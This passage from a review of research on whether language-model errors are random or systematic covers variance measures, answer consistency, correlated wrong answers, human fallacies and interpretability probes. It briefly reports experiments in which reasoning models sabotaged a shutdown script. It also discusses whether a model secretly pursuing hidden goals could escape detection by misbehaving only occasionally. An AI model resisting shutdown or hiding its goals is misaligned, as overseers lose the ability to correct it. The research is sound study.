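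The critique is that a large share of variance need not be reassuring, because the measure ignores the size of the error. A very capable system might have a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would make its errors almost entirely incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goals the system pursued would differ between copies and over time. He added that a system secretly pursuing its own goals would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome.

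This reply works only if such a system misbehaves most of the time. A system that did the same harmful thing in one run out of ten and behaved well in the other nine would have an error-incoherence of 0.9, like the model in the bottom row of the table, even though its harmful runs all served the same goal. The researchers also acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals.

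Variation can even be the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice is easy to beat, so a perfect player chooses at random. A commenter pointed out that the measure could count such play as highly incoherent.

Another criticism is that the score combines failures with different causes. During a long task, a model may lose track of an instruction given at the start, never look for a fact it needs, or have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. The critic who drew these distinctions expects lost instructions to account for most of the extra variation in long tasks. A researcher could test this by repeating the instruction just before the decision and checking whether the model then behaves correctly. The critic hadn't run the test, so for now this is a plausible guess. If it is right, many failures that look random have an identifiable cause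 and a fairly simple remedy.

### Ambiguous questions and forced choices

A model can also change its answer without being wrong or confused. Graham and colleagues note that even a perfectly coherent model might do so if the question is ambiguous and its replies follow different reasonable readings, or if it has no preference among the options.

As an example of ambiguity, they cite experiments in which reasoning models sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down before they had finished a set of problems. The sabotage, which looked like self-preservation, largely stopped when other researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the work. As an example of indifference, they cite studies in which models had to choose which nation's citizens to save. The answers varied, but when another research group added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

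*The Hot Mess of AI* reports that Sonnet 4, when asked a two-option question about being disconnected, switched between A and B in almost every sample. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set. The same explanation may apply here, since a model with no settled view that had to choose a letter could behave this way. The explanation works less well for exam questions, which are meant to have one reading and one right answer. A model that wavers between two options on an exam question probably doesn't know the answer.

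To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either involved high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and allowed it to say that it was unsure or had no preference. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 20 replies into groups that no single person could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of these groups:

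H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here, pₖ is the share of replies in group k. H is 0 if all 20 replies are compatible, about 0.20 if one reply contradicts the other 19, and 0.69 if the replies split evenly between two positions.

The ordinary Claude and ChatGPT models averaged 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 replies took the same position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The researchers checked the sorting by shuffling the replies, using a smaller model as the judge, and comparing the results with an automatic measure of text similarity. These checks supported the original results.

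Models fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples were less consistent, with scores 0.10 to 0.85 higher (higher scores are worse). A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was, whereas the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. Some of the inconsistency may reflect general damage from the extra training, since the two least consistent models also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on the GSM8K maths problems. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data for another pair of models restored their consistency.

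Another specially trained model shows that an answer can recur even when the question changes. Its developers had trained it on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and it often identified itself as Hitler. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

The low scores for ordinary models don't mean that these models would also repeat their answers on hard problems. Graham and colleagues designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, and say it doesn't prove that the leading models are coherent. The test also doesn't measure whether a position is correct, so a model that made the same false claim 20 times would get a perfect score.

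### Do two wrong answers match?

The most direct way to find out whether a model repeats its mistakes is to set aside the correct answers and compare the wrong ones with each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number of those that give answer a. Suppose a model answers the question about the shop's pens eight times: twice correctly, four times with "56" and twice with "96". The six wrong answers form 15 pairs, seven of which match, so C is 7/15, or about 47 percent.

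Althoubi used this measure to study the effect of reasoning. Comparing reasoning models with other models can't isolate that effect, because they usually also differ in training data, size and much else. Qwen3 has a switch that turns its reasoning on or off without changing the model, so Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, asking each problem eight times at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME and AMC, which are sets of maths problems with open-ended answers, and from two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond, with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, with ten.

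| Chance that two wrong answers match | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

Reasoning made the wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. Even without reasoning, they were far from random. If a model chose at random among the wrong options, two of its wrong answers to the same question would match 33 percent of the time on GPQA-Diamond and 11 percent on MMLU-Pro.

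The two modes fail on different questions, which may distort the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model got at least two answers wrong on 117 problems without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Those 25 may be problems with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough problems left, and reasoning increased the matches in all nine. The excluded comparison, AMC with the larger model, had shown by far the biggest increase.

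The results for individual tests are uncertain, and several of their error ranges include no effect. The evidence is that the effects consistently go in the same direction, and it comes from two sizes of one model family. Althoubi also compared four reasoning models with four others. On MATH-500, every reasoning model had more matching errors than any of the others, but the two groups overlapped on the two multiple-choice tests.

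Althoubi's results seem to conflict with those of Hägele and colleagues, who found more variation with more reasoning. Part of the difference is that Althoubi switched reasoning on or off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts by models that were already reasoning. Althoubi cites another study in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point made their answers more varied and less accurate. Switching reasoning on could therefore make a model's mistakes less varied even if its longest attempts remain the most variable.

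Error-incoherence and the rate at which wrong answers match can also rise together. Suppose a model without reasoning gets a four-option question wrong 90 percent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Its error-incoherence is 0.4, and two wrong answers match 33 percent of the time. With reasoning, it is wrong only 30 percent of the time but always picks the same wrong option. Its error-incoherence rises to 0.7, and its wrong answers always match. Something similar may happen in practice, because reasoning also made Qwen3 right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half its answers were correct fell from an average of 37 percent to 14 percent.

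A model may choose the same letter twice because it favors that position, even if it has no consistent belief about the answer. Althoubi cites a study in which shuffling the options of a multiple-choice test cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 percent, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the position of the options. A general preference for option B can't easily explain why reasoning increased the matches, because the model and the options were the same with and without reasoning. It could still account for some of the matches in both cases, and shuffling the options between samples would show how many.

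*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) looks at questions where the majority answer was wrong. On many of them, every wrong sample gave the same answer, and wrong answers were more concentrated in reasoning-oriented models. Looking only at failed votes exaggerates how often mistakes agree, because a wrong answer is more likely to win when they do.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave a graduate economics exam to a range of models in five waves and added a misleading passage to some questions. The passage lowered accuracy about equally in reasoning and non-reasoning models. But it made models without a reasoning mode slightly more likely to repeat an answer across the waves, and models that reason by default slightly less likely. The study concludes that reasoning keeps a model from settling on a single wrong answer.

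The changes were small, about 1.5 percentage points in each direction if the consistency score runs from 0 to 1. The score also counts repeated correct answers as well as repeated mistakes, so a reasoning model that went from being right in all five waves to being right in three would score lower even if its two mistakes were identical. The study also compares different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap. Althoubi's comparison is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, but it doesn't test questions that contain a misleading passage.

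## Do models make the mistakes that people and other models make?

A model can repeat a mistake that no person and no other model would make. In January 2025, Schneier and Sanders claimed that AI errors, unlike human ones, don't cluster by topic. People tend to go wrong at the edges of what they know, so someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders wrote that a language model might be as likely to fail a calculus question as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and that it sounds just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

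Their essay gives examples rather than measurements, and they concede that some of the models' odd behavior resembles people's. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes how people answer opinion polls. Models sometimes guess a familiar place name such as "America" when asked about a less familiar place, much as people go with the first thing that comes to mind.

### Do errors cluster?

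People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, so their errors cluster in time. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for a similar pattern in small language models. In 12 experiments, a model answered the same set of questions 30 to 100 times, with a new random seed for every answer. If the model had good and bad runs, its errors on different questions would rise and fall together, but Ali found no sign of this. For Llama 3 8B, the test would have detected even a weak influence on all the borderline questions, but probably not one that affected only nine of them.

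Schneier and Sanders seem to be right on this point. The model has a different chance of getting each question wrong, and beyond that its failures behave as if they were independent. This doesn't tell us whether the questions it is likely to get wrong have anything in common.

Ali compared 24 models on 500 questions from MMLU. If some models lack a piece of knowledge that others have, each model should get the questions that need it either all right or all wrong. Overall skill produced the largest pattern of this kind, because strong models get most questions right. The next largest came from a preference for certain answer letters. Llama 3.2 1B answered "A" 81 percent of the time, so its results looked like knowledge of the questions whose correct option was A. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions.

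Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements of the options. A marginal pattern remained, but it disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two pairs of near-duplicates, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These results are evidence against large differences in what these models are good at, but errors could still cluster on topics that are hard for all of them. The test allows each question its own level of difficulty, so if every model does badly on calculus, it counts the calculus questions as difficult and doesn't detect a pattern. The test can also miss smaller differences between models: in simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

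Models' errors are concentrated on particular questions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had 32 models judge the relationship between short pieces of text. In one collection, all 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38 items. If each model had made its errors independently and at its usual rate on every item, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. According to the paper, differences in difficulty between items could explain this without any deeper similarity between the models. The errors may look random to us partly because the questions that are hard for a model aren't always hard for people.

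### A theory of human fallacies

To test whether models make human mistakes, researchers need to know which mistakes people would make. The erotetic theory of reasoning, which the philosopher Philipp Koralus developed with colleagues, makes unusually precise predictions. "Erotetic" means "to do with questions". Here is one of its standard examples:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
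- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60 percent of people say that Mary must have an ace. But John could have a queen and another player a jack, while Sally also has a king. The puzzle allows this, so Mary need not have an ace.

According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question about which of the two situations they are in, and the next statement as the answer. Sally's king matches the first situation, so they discard the second and conclude that Mary has an ace. Someone who asked whether Sally could also have a king in the second situation would avoid the mistake. Under the theory, people who ask enough questions like this will reason correctly.

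The theory also predicts that the order of the statements matters, because an answer has to come after its question. If people hear about Sally's king first, they are less likely to treat it as settling which situation holds. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) cites an experiment in which reversing the statements of a similar card puzzle made people less likely to make the mistake.

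Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also suggested that a language model could pick up the fallacies even from text in which people mostly reason well, because in the theory the same process leads to good and bad conclusions. Someone who hears "if there is an ace, there is a king" and then "there is an ace" will match the ace to a situation with a king in it, and this time correctly conclude that there is a king.

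In March 2023, three OpenAI models were given 61 problems and asked what, if anything, followed. GPT-3 committed the fallacy that the theory predicts people will commit on 18 percent of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 33 percent and GPT-4 on 34 percent. Correct answers rose from 56 percent for GPT-3 to 64 percent for GPT-4. If we count every answer that wasn't correct as an error, the predicted fallacies made up about 41 percent of GPT-3's errors and 94 percent of GPT-4's.

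This was a small test, and the problems came from a book about the theory. Several were versions of famous puzzles, whose usual wrong answers appear in many textbooks. The researchers changed some details, but the models could still have recognized the puzzles and repeated a well-known mistake.

### Testing the theory on 38 models

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, including Koralus, generated new problems instead of using famous puzzles. A program made random changes to basic logic problems and kept a result only if the theory predicted that people would draw a definite but invalid conclusion from it. It then put each of the 383 problems into one of 12 invented settings, so that knowledge of the world would neither help nor mislead. Such knowledge can mislead models because, as Lampinen and colleagues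 found, they share people's bias towards believable conclusions.

One problem is about an alchemist's discoveries:

- Either cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits.
- Cosmic dust grants immortality.

The prompt asks what, if anything, follows, and says that possibly nothing does. The tempting conclusion is that vital mercury affects spirits.

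GPT-4.1 mini translated each model's conclusion into logical notation, without seeing the original problem. One program then checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and another checked whether the theory predicted it. The main measure is the share of a model's errors that the theory predicts:

fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all logically incorrect answers

The 38 models ranged from a small Mistral model to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Richardson and colleagues compared the models' fallacy rates with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Models with higher ratings tended to have higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation of 0.36. For the 19 models with estimates of the computing power used in training, the correlation between that estimate and the fallacy rate was 0.49.

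The correlation between a model's rating and how often its conclusions were correct was almost exactly zero. On average, the models' conclusions were correct 40.6 percent of the time, with a range from 18.6 to 91.7 percent. The definition of "correct" may partly explain the lack of correlation, because any conclusion that follows from the premises counts, even one that merely repeats a premise.

A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation between models. The 38 models also include close relatives, such as Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, so they provide less independent evidence than 38 unrelated models would. Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rating and the number of predicted fallacies it produced, as opposed to the share of its errors that were predicted fallacies.

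Every problem was designed to elicit a fallacy, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The predictions come from the theory, not from people who tried these 383 problems. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

### What would chance give?

A fallacy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often wrong answers would match the theory's prediction by accident. The alchemist's problem mentions four facts and confirms one of them. A model that asserted one of the other three at random would always be wrong, and would match the prediction a third of the time. Longer problems have more possible wrong answers, so accidental matches are probably rarer.

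The first statement puts the tempting conclusion, that vital mercury affects spirits, right beside the confirmed fact. A model that repeated whatever came next to the confirmed fact would therefore do even better, matching the theory every time on this problem without treating anything as a question. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need problems on which this habit and the theory predict different mistakes.

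Accidental matches might even produce the link with ratings. If weaker models often give garbled conclusions that match no theory, then as models improve and answer more clearly, more of their errors will be simple, definite conclusions, and some of these will match the predictions by accident. The fallacy rate would then rise even if the models did not reason more like people.

### Reversing the premises

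People avoid fallacies when the order of the premises is reversed, so a stronger test of the theory is whether models do too. Reversing the order doesn't change the facts or the correct answer. Richardson and colleagues report that the reversal turned between 20 and 88 percent of a model's fallacies into correct answers, and that the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

Each model's percentage and test statistic together imply roughly how many predicted fallacies it had produced in the original order:

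| Model | Arena rating | Predicted fallacies in 383 problems | Share that became correct after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1398 | 25 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | About 110 | 37% |
| o1-mini | 1304 | 2 | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1292 | About 90 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 1068 | 26 | 88% |
| Mistral 7B (first version) | 1008 | 6 | 67% |

GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same rating, but Gemini produced over four times as many predicted fallacies. The reasoning model o1-mini made almost none of these mistakes. One model isn't enough to show that reasoning prevents them, but this result is a good reason to repeat the test on the reasoning models of 2026.

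The order effect fits the theory, though it may be smaller than the percentages suggest. Richardson and colleagues seem to have followed only the problems on which a model originally committed a fallacy. Some of those answers might have changed on any second attempt, and reversing the order could have caused new fallacies on other problems. Asking the questions twice in the original order would show how much of the improvement comes from reversing it.

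### When two models are wrong together

Comparing models with each other requires no theory of human reasoning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
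| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, usually 10 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if both guessed evenly among the wrong options | 33% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random guessing would predict. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for company and architecture.

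Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 percent of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Unrelated models would be very unlikely to agree on so many mistakes, so the simplest explanation is that one derives from the other or both from the same model.

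Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that every pair among 37 models matched on wrong answers on MMLU-Pro more often than uniform guessing would predict. For a typical pair, the excess was about 13 standard deviations. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also share some of their confident errors.

### Tempting wrong options

Even guessing is a weak standard of comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose the question about the shop's pens has the wrong options 96, 30 and 417. Among models that get it wrong, 70 percent choose 96 (the pens before the sale), 20 percent choose 30 (the pens sold) and 10 percent choose 417. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities will agree this often:

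0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

That is 54 percent agreement, close to the average on HELM, even though neither model influences the other's choice and they need not share any training data. The agreement is real and should still worry anyone who hopes that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. But it could come entirely from test writers choosing plausible wrong options for multiple-choice questions.

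Bradley also found that a model can favor an answer option for reasons unrelated to the question. He gave GPT-4o nine questions about short passages but left out the passages, and asked each question 1,200 times with the options shuffled. On three of the nine, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. He then removed the question as well and asked it to pick an answer from the list. On one of those three, it still favored the same option, so the question probably had little to do with the choice.

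The pull of an option also depends on the model. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analyzed the answers of 189 models to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. They started from a formula that psychologists use for human exams, in which the chance that a test-taker of ability θ chooses option k is:

P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

Here, cₖ is the option's basic appeal, and aₖ describes how that appeal changes with ability. The sum runs over all the options. Fei and colleagues added terms for a model's confidence, its tendency to choose options in certain positions, and how it guesses on hard questions. In one science question where the correct answer is the Sun, choosing Saturn is a sign of partial knowledge.

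A ranking of the models' abilities based only on their wrong answers had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking based on all their answers. A model's choice of wrong option is therefore far from arbitrary. These models were fairly easy to rank, since their sizes ranged from 70 million to 235 billion parameters. They also had to answer without a chain of thought, and a model that reasons first might choose different wrong options.

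### Agreement beyond temptation

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure how much two models agree beyond their shared tendency to pick certain options. They ran 38 models five times each on questions from ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate h, the average chance that two wrong answers to the same question match.

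They then looked at every case where at least one model in the pair was wrong, and counted how often both had given the same wrong answer. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and fail independently, the expected share is:

expected = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The final score corrects for this expected share as Cohen's kappa does. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they always fail together in the same way.

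Tieman and Markou found that the excess is positive but small. They divided the pairs into five groups by how similar the two models' open-ended writing was, measured by how much one reply helped a compression program shorten another. The average score was about 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. On some questions, pairs agreed less than expected.

Even this small excess may not show that the models share any habits, because the formula assumes that each model's error rate is the same on every question. Suppose two independent models are wrong 90 percent of the time on hard questions and 10 percent of the time on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. Each model's overall error rate is 50 percent, so the formula gives 25 percent as the share of questions on which both fail, but the actual share is 41 percent. If h is 0.54, as in the pens example, their score would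 be 0.24, higher than the averages that Tieman and Markou report.

Their adjustment accounts for tempting options but not for differences in difficulty, so we don't know how much agreement would remain after accounting for both. The comparison between similar and dissimilar pairs of models is more informative, because every pair answers questions from the same benchmarks. Models with similar writing styles do seem to fail in similar ways more often, even after accounting for their capability and how similar their replies are in meaning.

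### Questions that nearly every model misses

When nearly all models choose the same wrong answer, the answer key may be wrong. Bradley found 160 questions on MMLU-Pro that all 37 models missed. If the models had guessed evenly, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to each question. In fact, its share ranged from about 23 percent to 100 percent.

On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. Six of these questions were flawed, because either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. On those six, the models apparently agreed because their answer was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional and thinks most questions in the test have a single, correctly labeled answer.

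A few flawed questions can considerably raise the apparent agreement between models' errors. Suppose two models both make a real mistake on 10 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 40 percent of those. On another 3 percent of the questions, the answer key is wrong and both models give the same correct answer, which is marked as an error. The models will seem to agree on 7 out of every 13 shared errors, or 54 percent.

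Now suppose two better models are both really wrong on only 3 percent of the questions, and still give the same wrong answer on 40 percent of those. The flawed questions then make up half of the questions both models appear to get wrong, and their measured agreement rises to 70 percent. More accurate models would therefore seem to make more similar mistakes, even if their real mistakes were no more alike. This could explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found.

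Researchers can reduce the problem by checking popular wrong answers before counting them as errors. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues, collected 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to check by hand. The researchers reviewed every answer that came up at least six times, added the acceptable ones to the key, and marked the tests again.

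Flawed answer keys and tempting options can't explain all shared errors, because models also share errors on questions without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so they tended to overestimate or underestimate the same things. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average shared error by only 5.3 percent.

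With a correlation this high, asking more models helps surprisingly little. The average of N answers whose errors have a correlation of r is about as reliable as this many independent answers:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 30 answers from different models and a correlation of 0.59, the result is about 1.65.

This is a looser kind of agreement than giving the same wrong answer, because two estimates can both be too high and still differ. Tan and colleagues found an overlap of only 9.6 percent between different models' errors when they looked at free-form answers that models repeated in every sample.

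### Do more capable models think alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether models become more similar as they improve. For each question, they used the probabilities that two models gave to each option to calculate the chance that both would choose the same one. They then subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and rescaled the result so that 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement.

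Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both MMLU-Pro and another test of reasoning, the more accurate models were more similar. The researchers conclude that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They checked whether hard questions were responsible, but similarity was only slightly higher on those questions.

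Their baseline also assumes that a model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Tempting options will therefore raise the score, but they don't easily explain why it should rise with accuracy. Suppose two independent models choose wrong options in the proportions from the pens example. They score about 0.08 if both are right half the time, but about 0.02 if both are right 80 percent of the time, because they have fewer errors on which to agree. To produce the trend, temptation would have to become stronger or more uniform in better models. Fei and colleagues make this plausible by showing that the appeal of a wrong option changes with ability.

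Flawed answer keys may also contribute, though probably less than on easier tests. Goel and colleagues deliberately chose tests on which even the best models still made many real mistakes.

Shared errors can inflate scores when one model grades another, because the grader will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from the grader's own company. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, compared with 67 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, scored with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model got 51 percent.

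## What inside the model produces the mistakes?

Two models that choose the same wrong answer may have reached it in different ways, and comparing their answers can't show whether they did. To find out, researchers look at the numbers inside each model. A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons then transforms it. Anyone who has a model's files can record these activations, or change them and see how that affects the answer.

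An error can have a cause without being coherent. Given the same text and random seed, the program should do the same calculation, so every wrong answer has a cause, including 417 pens. Knowing the cause helps if it lets us predict which mistakes the model will make. Even a predictable mistake may be meaningless, as when a model favors option B regardless of its content.

### Probes, traced circuits and interventions

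A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, they might record the activations while a model answers thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark from the activations. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it.

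A traced circuit is a map of which parts of a model influenced which others as it produced an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such maps for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first built a stand-in for the model that replaced its neurons with 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the map showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues treat each map as a hypothesis about the real model because it describes the stand-in. They found the maps satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

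An intervention changes some of the real model's activations while it runs. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This answer is wrong for a question about Dallas, but it follows from an intermediate step, California, that never appeared in the text.

Only interventions directly support claims about causes, but they have limits. Disabling any highly active part of a model may spoil its answers, so a good experiment also disables something that should be irrelevant. Some changes work only at unnatural strengths. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of opposites, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation. Even if changing one part of a model produces a mistake, that part may not cause the mistakes users see.

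### Errors of planning in a small model

Commercial models learn from so much text that nobody can be sure which problems they have seen. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems. Most of the models had 12 layers and the basic design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

Here is a much simplified problem of this type. The library has 5 lamps, the gym has 3 more lamps than the library, and the hall has 2 more than the library. How many lamps does the hall have? The solver has to work out the library's number before it can compute the hall's, and it doesn't need the gym's. In the training data, every solution contained only the needed steps, in an order that worked. The models solved about 99 percent of new problems of the same difficulty, and the problems had billions of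 possible structures, too many to memorize.

Ye and colleagues trained three probes to detect whether a given quantity was needed, whether it was ready, and whether it was both. To test a quantity, they cut the text off, added the quantity's name, and read the activations at the end. They used the first probe between the question and the solution, and the other two before each sentence of the solution. The same method worked much worse on an untrained model, so most of the information must have come from training.

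They then compared the readings with the models' mistakes. In the table, the ranges cover problems of different lengths and formats.

| Quantities tested | What the probe read | Probe accuracy on quantities in general | Probe accuracy on these quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded ones that the model computed anyway | Needed? | 89.6–98.5% | 16.5–49.2% |
| First wrong step in a failed solution | Ready? | 98.5–99.3% | 57.1–76.6% |
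| First wrong step in a failed solution | Ready and needed? | 97.7–99.5% | 39.6–60.6% |

When a model computed a quantity it didn't need, the probe had usually classified that quantity as needed before the model wrote its first word. This is the basis for the claim that some mistakes are visible before the solution starts. However, these mistakes were unnecessary steps in otherwise correct solutions, and they were so rare on ordinary problems that Ye and colleagues had to swap in a different question to get enough of them.

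The evidence about wrong answers is weaker. Ye and colleagues write that errors mainly arise because the model's internal state wrongly marks a quantity as ready, or as ready and needed. The "ready" probe made this mistake on 23 to 43 percent of the first wrong steps, and the combined probe on 39 to 60 percent. These rates are far above the usual one or two percent, so the link is real. But in roughly half of the cases, the combined probe correctly indicated that the quantity should not come next, and the model wrote it anyway. The figures cover only first wrong steps that the model should not have attempted yet, so they exclude arithmetic errors.

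The model's layers process the added name of the quantity along with the problem, and they may work out whether the quantity is needed only at that point. The reading would then not show what the model had already computed. The wording of a problem might also cause both the false reading and the error, so that the two occur together without the first causing the second. A direct test would be to change the activations that mark a quantity as ready and see whether the model then attempts the computation too early.

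The number of layers in a model seems to affect which problems it plans badly. The model has to work backward from the question to identify the quantities it needs, and some are many links away. Ye and colleagues found that early layers identified needed quantities close to the question, while only later layers reliably identified distant ones. A model with few layers should therefore plan long problems badly, however wide its layers are. Consistent with this, a deep, narrow model solved longer problems than a four-layer model twice its size.

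These errors have a pattern, since we can partly predict where they will occur. If the model computes the lamps in the hall before those in the library, it has to add 2 to a number it doesn't have. The sums in these problems wrap around at 23, so any number from 0 to 22 would look equally plausible. Computing the hall too early is an intelligible mistake, but the number the model writes could be arbitrary.

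Ye and colleagues report that GPT-4 and GPT-4o also computed unneeded quantities and tried to compute others before they had the values needed to do so. The researchers could see only what those models wrote, so the resemblance doesn't show that the cause is the same.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Schoolchildren add with a procedure that works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't separate the digits.

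The researchers used activation patching to find the components that mattered. While the model works on "226 − 68 =", they replace one component's activation with the one it had on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifts from 158 toward 38, that component matters. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the later half of the model promoted the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of the behavior.

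Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to simple rules, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics". One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others are active when, for instance, the first number is even. No single rule determines the answer, but together they give 158 the highest score.

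Some of the evidence for this comes from controlled experiments in which researchers switched off neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, which helps explain why the drop wasn't larger. Switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that don't apply.

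To see what errors this predicts, suppose that only three rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds one point to the numbers it covers:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 417 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

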